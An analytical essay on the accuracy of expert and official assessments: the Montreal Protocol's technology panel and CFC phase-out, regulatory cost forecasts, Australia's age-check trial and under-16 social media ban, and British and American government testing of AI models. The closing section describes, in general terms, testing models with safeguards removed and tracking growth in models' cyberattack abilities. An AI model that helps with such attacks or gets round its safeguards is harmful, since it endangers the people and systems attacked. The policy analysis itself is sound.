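Early studies of whether countries could give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were too pessimistic, like some early studies of test detection. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic chemicals to cool refrigerators, blow foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but CFCs looked much harder to replace in their other uses.

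In 1979 two studies estimated how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs at any price. RAND, working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put the maximum at 25%, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50%. Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, describes both in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002). The researchers relied on surveys and interviews with industry experts, who knew the most about possible substitutes but had little reason to find any. By 1996, American companies had stopped making CFCs for almost every domestic use.

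The companies were not necessarily lying. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Whether a phase-out was feasible therefore depended partly on whether governments demanded one. In September 1986, according to the physicist Art Hobson, an alliance of 500 American producers and users ended 12 years of opposition and supported international limits. Its chairman said a new scientific assessment had changed the industry's view. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) mentions another possible motive, since DuPont owned patents on several promising substitutes and could gain market share.

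Warnings about cost continued after governments had agreed to end production. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, predicted in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the American phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade in refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The forecast is hard to check because the costs would have been spread over millions of repair bills, and many owners kept old equipment running on recycled CFCs until it wore out.

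### How the panel works

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed developed countries to halving their consumption of the five main CFCs by 1999. The treaty also required its members, known as parties, to review the limits regularly with the help of experts. A technology panel started work in 1988, and in 1990 it became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

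Governments nominate the panel's members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists 21 members from 12 countries, 10 of them from developing countries. Five committees do most of the detailed work, covering foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a pesticide), medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Each committee should have about 20 members, many of them engineers from companies that use the chemicals or make alternatives.

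Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members serve as individual experts and may not take instructions from governments or employers. Committees work by consensus but must report minority views. The main panel can add comments to a committee's report, but it can't change the findings beyond agreed corrections. The panel does not recommend policy or judge how well any country is carrying out the treaty.

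The committees divide the problem by use. A refrigeration engineer has to judge whether a certain type of compressor will run on a certain substitute, how safely, at what cost and how soon, rather than whether the world can live without CFCs. Each committee then estimates how far its sector could cut consumption by a given date. Governments can act on these estimates quickly, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification.

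The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which commissioned the panel's reports, were an unusual client. Some governments wanted faster cuts and others wanted slower ones, so no single answer would have pleased them all, whereas a city that orders a tram appraisal generally wants a particular answer.

### What the early judgements got right

| Assessment | What the panel judged feasible | What governments decided |
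|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Cutting the five main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000 | In 1990, to end them by 2000 |
| 1991 | Ending nearly all use in developed countries between 1995 and 1997 | In 1992, to end production in developed countries by January 1996 |

Most developed countries met the 1996 deadline. Russia missed it and went on producing CFCs until 2000, smugglers supplied some American garages, and makers of asthma inhalers received exemptions into the 2010s. With those exceptions, the 1991 judgement was about right, and the 1989 one was too cautious by around four years. (It did say "at least", so strictly speaking it wasn't wrong.)

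Solvents had looked especially difficult to replace. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to wash off flux, a chemical that helps solder stick to circuit boards, and American military specifications required many suppliers to clean their boards this way. Engineers from the companies, the armed forces and the EPA tested alternatives against CFC-113 and found several that worked. Some factories switched to water or to solvents made from orange peel. Others used a flux that left so little residue that the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, stopped using CFC-113 around the start of 1992 and reported that it had spent about $1 million and saved about $4 million. The company had reason to advertise its success, but its results were far from the disaster industry had feared.

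Car air conditioners switched to a new chemical, HFC-134a. Harrington and colleagues report that nobody had a commercial process for making it in 1986, yet most new American car air conditioners used it from 1991. HFC-134a met the standard the treaty set in 1987 because it does not harm ozone. But it is a greenhouse gas more than a thousand times as powerful as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back this family of chemicals too.

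The costs are more complicated than the dates. The United States issued fewer and fewer permits to make or import CFCs, so the price of CFCs rose until enough users gave them up. If a factory switches when CFCs reach $7 a kilogram, switching presumably costs it about $7 for each kilogram avoided. The market price is therefore a rough measure of the marginal cost, meaning the cost of the last and most expensive cuts.

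*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared these prices with two sets of forecasts. Estimates from May 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, used mainly in foams and refrigeration, but modestly too low for CFC-113. Estimates from August 1988, after the treaty, were too low. Hammitt partly blames the accelerated schedule, which forced users to make cuts before the cheapest new technologies were ready. He had worked on RAND's CFC research in the 1980s, so he was partly checking his former team's forecasts. The CFC-113 result is consistent with Northern Telecom's savings, because a company that switches early at low cost has little effect on what the last users have to pay.

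### Parson's explanation

Parson writes that the panel's judgements of what was feasible usually proved accurate or somewhat conservative. He doesn't count how many were right or wrong, so nobody can calculate the panel's calibration from his account. The need for consensus may explain some of the caution, since one sceptical engineer can keep the panel from agreeing on a bold estimate.

He thinks the panel succeeded mainly because companies gained from sending good people. The 50% cut seriously threatened American users, who had already given up aerosols, the one large use that was easy to replace. On the committees, engineers from rival companies could work together, without breaking competition law, on problems that even the largest company would have struggled to solve alone. They also learned where the market was going and earned the respect of other leading experts.

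Companies could still have used the panel to promote their products, so the organisers chose members who knew the same technology but had different interests. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to pay for it wanted a slower one, and each side could recognise the other's exaggerations. The organisers excluded CFC producers from the first assessment because negotiators distrusted them, then admitted them in 1990.

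The approach worked less well in some of the panel's own activities. According to Parson, when members thought they could block further controls, serious experts stayed away and the reports were technically weak. When a judgement could make or ruin a particular company, members stopped sharing what they knew. These comparisons strengthen his argument, because a single panel's success could have had many other causes. By 1989, for instance, the science was much more alarming than in 1979, and engineers had had another ten years to find substitutes.

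Parson also points out that an assessment of technology can change what it assesses. The engineers who found a way to clean circuit boards persuaded their colleagues to use it. A finding that a 95% cut was feasible led governments to require deeper cuts, and the new limits gave companies a reason to make the finding true. The panel's record is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill. The pessimistic studies of 1979 may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since they gave governments a reason to wait.

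### Methyl bromide

Farmers injected methyl bromide into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The chemical destroys ozone, so in 1997 governments agreed that developed countries should stop using it by 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses", where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

During the 1990s the panel's methyl bromide committee judged that alternatives existed, or soon would, for more than 90% of uses. Yet the United States asked for exemptions for 2005 equal to about 39% of its 1991 use. Governments could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held a special one in March 2004 and allowed about 35%, then raised the total to about 37% that November. Environmental groups accused the American government of protecting its growers. Critics also attacked the methods of the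 committee, which had to judge each application, and later that year governments rewrote its procedures.

Both sides could cite feasibility because they judged it by different standards. A substitute that killed the pests in a field trial might fail in another soil, lack a state regulator's approval, or reduce the harvest enough for a Californian grower to lose sales to Mexican competitors. Industry experts had less reason to solve these problems than the electronics engineers had, because growers could realistically hope to keep the old chemical. Parson expects assessments to be weak in this situation.

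The American exemptions shrank every few years and ended after 2016. The committee was right that growers could manage almost entirely without methyl bromide, but the change took more than a decade longer than the treaty planned. The treaty still allows exporters to fumigate goods such as timber with methyl bromide, and in 2026 TEAP was still assessing heat, irradiation and other gases as replacements.

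### Emissions that should not have existed

In May 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam companies in China that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government took action, but the source of the rest of the increase remains uncertain because few monitoring stations were near enough to other possible sources.

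The panel had correctly judged that foam makers could do without CFC-11. But a good substitute won't stop a factory from using a cheaper banned chemical if nobody checks, and the panel's rules kept it from judging whether countries were complying. Scientists measuring the air discovered the problem, and the panel's task force later helped by estimating that somebody must have been making tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year, mostly for foam.

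Governments have since asked the panel more questions of this kind. TEAP (2025) lists 11 topics for its 2026 assessment, including emissions from chemical factories and the difficulty of maintaining phase-outs that countries have completed. The panel also planned a report for September 2026 on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues found record emissions of HFC-23, even though countries' reports implied a steep fall. The panel therefore has to find out whether factories are actually destroying the gas, as well as whether they are able to.

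The early successes are open to a different doubt, because halon 1301, which puts out fires in aircraft, is still used three decades after developed countries stopped producing it. The 1994 deadline for ending production, two years before the one for CFCs, was feasible only because users could recycle existing stocks. Airlines still depend on those stocks, and the panel has again updated its estimate of when they will run out. TEAP (2026) warned governments in July that many countries lack the means to refill high-pressure fire-suppression systems.

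### Members' interests and the treaty's fund

Parson's account depends on members' interests balancing one another, so it matters that other people can see those interests. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat requires members to declare jobs, shares, patents and consultancies every year. A member may keep commercial secrets but must then stay out of related discussions. Strong opinions and past interests do not count as conflicts. If the panel can't settle a dispute by consultation, it needs a three-quarters majority to exclude one of its own members from a piece of work.

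Some of the experts who prepare the panel's assessments have worked for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. Marta Pizano, who co-chairs both the panel and its methyl bromide committee, declared in 2025 that she was an independent consultant who often worked for those agencies. Richer countries finance the projects in developing countries through the Multilateral Fund. In 2026 the panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Suely Carvalho, a co-chair of the task force that prepared the estimate, had retired in 2013 as head of the UN Development Programme's Montreal Protocol unit.

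Neither declaration is evidence of bias, and people who have never run such projects would probably estimate their cost badly. But experts with this background may tend to see the same needs. Fewer of them have a reason to argue for a smaller fund than there were substitute makers with a reason to argue for a faster phase-out. The main check comes from the governments that will pay. According to IISD (2026), they and the recipient countries gave the panel further guidance in July 2026 for a supplementary report, which they will use when they negotiate the size of the fund in November.

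### Forecasts of regulatory cost

The CFC forecasts of 1986 are part of a wider pattern. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts with later results for 28 rules, mostly American and covering pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 rules and underestimated them for only three. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, the chance of at least 14 overestimates in 17 errors would be under 1%.

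The 1999 version of the study covered 25 rules. It counted a forecast as accurate if the forecast was within 25% of the result or gave a range that included the result. Its case histories show why "cheaper than expected" can mean different things.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Later estimate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in factories, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | Companies found a better production process |
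| Coke ovens at three steel companies, 1976 | $91 million | $5–7 million | The companies did not fully comply |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Foreign competition made the industry modernise |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Regulators overlooked an existing substitute |

The vinyl chloride rule was a bargain, but the coke oven rule was cheap largely because companies did less than it required. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main American agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. The agencies consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, probably because companies with more freedom found solutions that regulators had not considered.

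Regulatory procedure also pushes cost estimates upwards. Regulators may have to show a court that companies can comply, so they base the cost on proven equipment and sometimes deliberately estimate a maximum. They may also weaken a rule just before issuing it without updating the estimate. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, but have no reason to correct ones that are too high. If regulators started with equal numbers of overestimates and underestimates, companies would have to get nearly four-fifths of the underestimates corrected for complaints alone to produce the 14-to-3 split.

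This may also be why official forecasts of regulation err in the opposite direction from forecasts of railways. A regulated company will draw attention to a low estimate of the cost, but a transport department and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to do so.

The sample is biased. Economists like to study permit markets, which supplied many of the largest overestimates, and the sample leaves out rules without good later data. The EPA partly funded the research, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. The agency has an interest in the finding that regulation costs less than expected, but not in the finding that rules often remove less pollution than promised. The economist Frank Ackerman's review of this research examines the White House budget office's claim that regulators more often underestimate costs or overestimate benefits.

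Later work has made the pattern less certain. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. It called the earlier evidence of overestimation "largely suggestive", because earlier reviews used small, overlapping samples and rough measures of cost. Few of the newer studies could measure a rule's total cost either. But for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the EPA had predicted, so even a forecast that got the total cost right could have done so by luck.

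Agencies can also misjudge a rule's benefits. The Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, reports that a later project by Resources for the Future, where Harrington and his colleagues worked, checked the forecast benefits of 22 rules or requirements. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and been fairly accurate about the other six. An agency can therefore overestimate both a rule's costs and its benefits. Fraas and his colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they decide how they will measure its results and which data they will need.

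## Australia's trial of online age checks

Regulators usually estimate a rule's effects before adopting it, but Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts before the government's trial of age-checking technology had produced any results. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act in late November 2024. The government commissioned the trial that same month, according to China Daily (2025), or in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Australia releases Age Assurance Technology Trial final report*. The contractor published preliminary findings in June 2025, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, released the final report on 31 August. The law took effect on 10 December.

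The trial therefore could not influence whether Australia had a minimum age, or whether it should be 16. A bad result might have led the government to delay the law, but that would have embarrassed both main parties, which had supported it. The trial was mainly useful for putting the law into practice. The law requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had to tell them what that meant. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* describes the trial as part of the evidence for this guidance. A favourable report would also help ministers answer any company that called compliance impossible.

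### The contractor and the products

Australia's Department of Infrastructure commissioned the trial from the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation that tests and certifies age-checking products. The department calls it an "independent provider". It was independent of the government, and an ethics committee and an impartiality panel oversaw its work. But its usual customers are the vendors whose products it was assessing, and laws that require age checks increase demand for certificates. An organisation outside the industry would have known less about testing these products. Still, the organisers of the ozone panel deliberately chose experts with opposing interests, whereas the trial's advisory board, which included members from civil society, universities and industry, had no control over the testing.

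The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) says that vendors volunteered for the trial and rated the maturity of their own products on a nine-point scale. The trial concentrated on products at level seven or above, so those it assessed were probably better than average. It covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, but did not test them all in the same way or rank them, because the aim was to find out whether the technologies as a whole worked. Some large platforms supplied only documents and interviews about their own checks.

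Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, reviewed the plan for the trial and praised it. The contractor printed his statement under the heading "Independent Validation", but he was commenting on the plan, so his praise is not evidence that the trial's findings were right.

About 1,250 to 1,300 people took part in the school trials, at 11 schools in five states and territories. Mystery shoppers also tried the products. The trial covered three main ways to check someone's age:

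- Verification finds a date of birth in a passport or other record, then confirms that the record belongs to the user, for example by matching a selfie to the passport photo.
- Estimation uses software to guess an age from a face, a voice or hand movements, without needing to know who the person is.
- Inference works from other facts, such as a user's school year, electoral enrolment or spending. Someone on the electoral roll, for instance, is probably an adult.

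Services can combine these methods, for example by scanning a face first and asking for a document only when the result is doubtful.

### Errors around the age of 16

Facial age estimation matters most for this law because many teenagers have no suitable document. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives error rates for six products estimating whether someone was at least 16. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical service with 100,000 users at each age from 13 to 20 and two million older users.

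| True age | Users | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100,000 | 38.3% | 38,310 admitted |
| 14 | 100,000 | 59.4% | 59,370 admitted |
| 15 | 100,000 | 73.3% | 73,260 admitted |
| 16 | 100,000 | 13.9% | 13,900 refused |
| 17 | 100,000 | 8.7% | 8,660 refused |
| 18 to 20 | 300,000 | 2.4% to 6.3% | 12,710 refused |
| 21 and over | 2,000,000 | 1.4% | 28,800 refused |

The service would admit about 171,000 of its 300,000 children, or 57%. It would also wrongly challenge about 41,500 adults and 22,600 people aged 16 or 17, so a third of everyone it refused would be old enough to have an account.

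Random error alone doesn't explain these mistakes. If the software were equally likely to guess too high or too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would pass, since all of them are under 16. So the products either tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages or had a lenient pass mark. A company could correct either problem by requiring a higher estimated age.

The contractor left out two other products because their consistently poor results would have skewed the figures "unfairly". That makes sense for judging what good products can do, but a platform might buy a bad one. The 15-year-olds' rate comes from only 374 tests. If each child tried all six products once, only about 60 children took part, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, rather than 4.5 for 374 separate children. Even at the bottom of that range, most 15-year-olds passed.

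The summary does not report this. Its page of key statistics gives the average error of the best products (1.3 to 1.5 years) and the rate at which adults passed an 18+ check, but no rate for children who wrongly passed. The text next to the detailed table discusses only people who were wrongly refused. It gives rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the table lists 13.9% and 8.7%.

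The contractor, the Age Check Certification Scheme, proposed a buffer as the remedy. By its figures, a service could safely admit anyone who looks about 19 or 20 or older, refuse anyone who looks younger than about 12 or 13, and ask everyone in between for other evidence. This would spare most adults a second check, but most of the teenagers the law is meant to sort would need one. Document checks were much more accurate, at about 97% with mystery shoppers, but a 16-year-old may have neither a passport nor a learner's permit, and the law forbids companies from making government identity documents the only way to prove one's age. The contractor acknowledged that limited access to records makes it hard to verify children's exact ages, and suggested letting services check ages against school or health records without seeing the records themselves.

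Accuracy also varied between groups. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years, or 18% more, for those with the darkest. The contractor judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring. It used this rule because the relevant technical standard was ambiguous. It listed consistent performance "including Indigenous populations" among the headline findings in the main report, but conceded in Part D that its subgroup samples had been inadequate.

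The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. This can be true even if the contractor's figures for skin tone are right, because people with similar skin tones can have different ancestry.

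### What "can be done" meant

The trial's first two headline findings were that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively" and that no substantial technological limitations prevented its use "to meet policy goals". The contractor declined to say how many errors would be acceptable, calling this a policy question. It was right to leave the choice to the government, but without a standard nobody could say whether a product that passes 73% of 15-year-olds is "effective".

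The contractor answered critics of the error rates by writing that it was a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the technology to expect estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error or a buffer. It also stated that the trial did not assess any particular law or decide whether governments should require age checks. Because the contractor gave these warnings clearly and published the unflattering table, selective framing explains the favourable headline better than deliberate misrepresentation does. The headline was about whether working products exist, but parents wanted to know whether under-16s would stop using social media and be better off as a result.

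The claim that age checks can be done "privately" also needed qualification. Most vendors deleted data quickly, but the contractor found that some kept full copies of users' documents or biometric data in case investigators later wanted them.

Other people dropped more of the qualifications. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quotes the trial's director, Tony Allen, saying in June 2025 that there were "no significant technological barriers", two months before the detailed error rates came out. Its *AVPA laud findings from age assurance tech trial* reports that the vendors' trade association called the trial's preliminary findings "a strong endorsement" of its industry. When the final report appeared, Wells presented it as evidence that platforms had access to technology that could better protect young people. That was a reasonable reading, since companies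 could do much more than ask children for their date of birth, but it did not mean that the products would keep most children out.

### What happened to accounts and use

eSafety's first official results, *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, cover only the first half of December 2025. By March, companies had removed over 310,000 more, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. Removed accounts are an output, like the completed projects that agencies counted in Afghanistan. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so companies had removed more than two accounts per child, and many of these accounts were presumably duplicates or abandoned.

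The regulator is also following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. eSafety's *Early days* (2026) compares a survey from November and December 2025 with one from March and April 2026. The table's first two rows come from Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*, and the other two from Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
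|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children under 16 using social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about 10 percentage points, or some 200,000 children, far fewer than 4.7 million. The share using the services at all fell by less than half as much. Assuming every account holder used the services, the share using them without an account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%. The law covers only accounts, so children can still legally watch videos without logging in, and much of this use would have continued even with perfect compliance.

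The survey may understate the law's effect. Children were a few months older in the second round, and use normally rises with age. Some may also have lost accounts before answering the first round, which ran into December. But the survey could also overstate the effect, because children may be less willing to admit to using an account once companies are supposed to remove it.

Independent surveys also found that most under-16s were still using the services. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and reported in *The BMJ* that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted services after three months, mostly through their own accounts. They found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect. Their figures may differ from the regulator's partly because their sample had no 10- or 11-year-olds, who are less likely to have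 accounts. A survey by the research company Pureprofile put continued use at 78%, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

By June, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was complaining that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026).

### Weak technology or weak enforcement

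The Pureprofile survey helps to separate the two. Only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. That rate is close to the 57% in the example above, so the trial's detailed table predicted the products' performance fairly well. But only about 15% of all children had got through a scan, so most of the 78% still using the services had never needed to.

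The regulator similarly found that about half of the children who kept their accounts had never been asked to verify their age. This suggests weak enforcement, though faulty technology may be partly responsible. Platforms often use software that infers users' ages to decide whom to check, so a child who entered a false birth date may never get a face scan if the software detects no sign that the account belongs to a child. An outsider can't easily tell whether the software was poor or the company had set it to flag very few people.

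Other failures are clearly the companies' fault. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some platforms invited children to take an age check even after the children had given an age under 16. Better software would not fix that. Some platforms made it hard to report underage accounts or did too little to stop children from opening new ones.

Platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed, so the error rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of how many get through. One platform allowed an average of 24 face scans a day before reversing the practice, according to FBC News. If each scan were independent, a 13-year-old with a 38% chance of passing once would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The true figure is probably lower because repeated scans of the same face tend to produce the same mistake,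 although a child can change the lighting or the angle.

Companies have a reason to be lenient, because every child they remove is a lost user. In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. Parliament toughened enforcement in September, and the maximum fine doubled to A$99 million, or about US$65 million. A company with revenue of US$200 billion a year takes in that much in about three hours. In November the government was still preparing a lawsuit, and Reddit was asking the High Court to strike down the law. *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) describes a separate law, passed that month, that allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue but will not take effect for a year.

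Defenders of the trial blame the companies. Kirra Pendergast, who sat on its advisory board, argues in Safe on Social's *We Banned Social Media From Our Children* (2026) that the technology question "was answered before the law took effect" and that the only question left was whether platforms were willing to comply. But in court, the government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, said it was unclear whether weak technology or platforms' failure to use it was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*. He may have been avoiding a claim that the government would have to prove in its own lawsuit. Still, he could have cited the trial if it had settled the question as firmly as its headline implied.

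The evidence so far suggests that weak enforcement was the larger problem in the first months, because many children never faced a check. But stricter enforcement alone would not be enough. If platforms had scanned every child aged 13 to 15 once with an average product from the trial, more than half would still have passed. Platforms could catch more children by adding a buffer and asking for documents, but this would inconvenience older teenagers and some adults. Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd, who study technology and society, warned in *MIT Technology Review* in October that tougher checks would make more people hand over sensitive documents and could push young users towards less-moderated sites.

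### Whether children are better off

The law's stated aim is to protect children's mental health, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026). The early results do not establish whether it has done so. Three months is a short time for children's mental health to improve, particularly when most of them still use the services.

The changes in messaging and parents' knowledge are ambiguous. Messaging friends may be better for a child than scrolling through a feed, or it may move bullying somewhere that parents and moderators can't see. Parents who know less about their children's use are less able to help when something goes wrong, a drawback that a test of age-checking products could not have revealed.

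Peter Malinauskas, the South Australian premier who first proposed a ban, never expected it to keep every child out. He told CBS News (*Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*) that children use social media less than they would without a shared standard, and that part of the aim was to reach them before they got hooked. On this view, a fair test will take years, because it depends on children who were 9 or 10 when the law began. The public seems willing to wait. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82% of Australian adults supported the restrictions in spring 2026.

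The effect will be hard to measure even then, because the law applied to the whole country at once and left no similar group of Australian children exempt. Researchers could compare Australia with countries that adopted restrictions later or not at all, or compare children just under 16 with those just over. But 16-year-olds may also use a service less once their younger friends have left it, which would hide part of the effect in the comparison by age.

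## Government testing of AI models and their safeguards

The products in Australia's trial only had to work out a person's age, but general-purpose AI models can do thousands of tasks, including harmful ones such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable models, often before companies release them. The best-known institutes, in Britain and the United States, cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

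Much of their work is capability testing, which measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-protected computer network. Companies often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to help would look less capable than it is. The result is only a minimum, because if testers can't get a model to do something in a week, someone with more time or better tools still might.

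The institutes also test the safeguards, the training and filters that are supposed to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A company might reasonably sell access to a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards are strong. But safeguards offer little protection once a company lets people download the model, because users can remove them and the company can't recall the copies.

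Some developers also write a safety case, an argument that their model is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers have to judge the developer's reasoning as well as its test results, and need to know a good deal about how the company will use the model.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud. DSIT, the science and technology department that ran the institute, announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were open about this choice, but it means a good result from the institute is no evidence that a model treats people fairly.

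The AI Security Institute has reported funding of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT planned to give it £60m a year for the four years to March 2030. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the government promised the institute an extra £120m in October 2026, equal to half the planned four-year total.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also took on AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*). The same department therefore promotes AI and tests it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, worried that civil servants leave when governments reorganise their departments at random (Raconteur's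 *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*).

The American institute is much smaller. It received $10m in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte has a bill that would give it $20m a year, but he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100m. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much and its staff at more than three times. (At October's exchange rate, £66m was nearly nine times $10m, so the first ratio may be too low.)

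The US center also began as an AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of the Commerce Department, but officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

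In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders can no longer judge most of this work, because in June administration officials, including the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Five months later the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026)). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

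The centre has good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks computers could help attackers. But a general halt to publication also hides results that would help nobody do harm, such as how rival models compare. If the centre publishes nothing, people outside the government cannot find out whether its judgements prove right.

The British institute publishes general reports, but many of its findings about particular models appear in the documents that developers issue with a new release. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none from the American centre. This is good evidence that the institute finds real problems, but weaker evidence that companies fix them, because a company is unlikely to publish the findings it ignored.

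Even a good test may not influence the government's decision. In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its work had little effect on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

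### How the British institute's judgements have held up

The British institute has published enough to allow a rough check of its accuracy. One of its main measures is the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded both trends.

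Suppose the best model today can complete tasks that take one hour. If the length of tasks that the best model can complete doubles every eight months, it will reach eight hours in two years (2^(24/8) = 8). If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach about 34 hours (2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34). An official who planned the country's cyber defences around the November estimate would have been preparing for much weaker attackers than the 4.7-month estimate implies.

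The institute underestimated the trend twice. Its incentives don't explain this, since it gets more money when AI looks dangerous and so might be expected to overestimate. A likelier cause is that each estimate depended on only a few models, and a few strong releases can change the slope a lot. Two errors in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias, particularly as the estimates shared much of their data. To its credit, the institute revised its figure within three months and published the revision.

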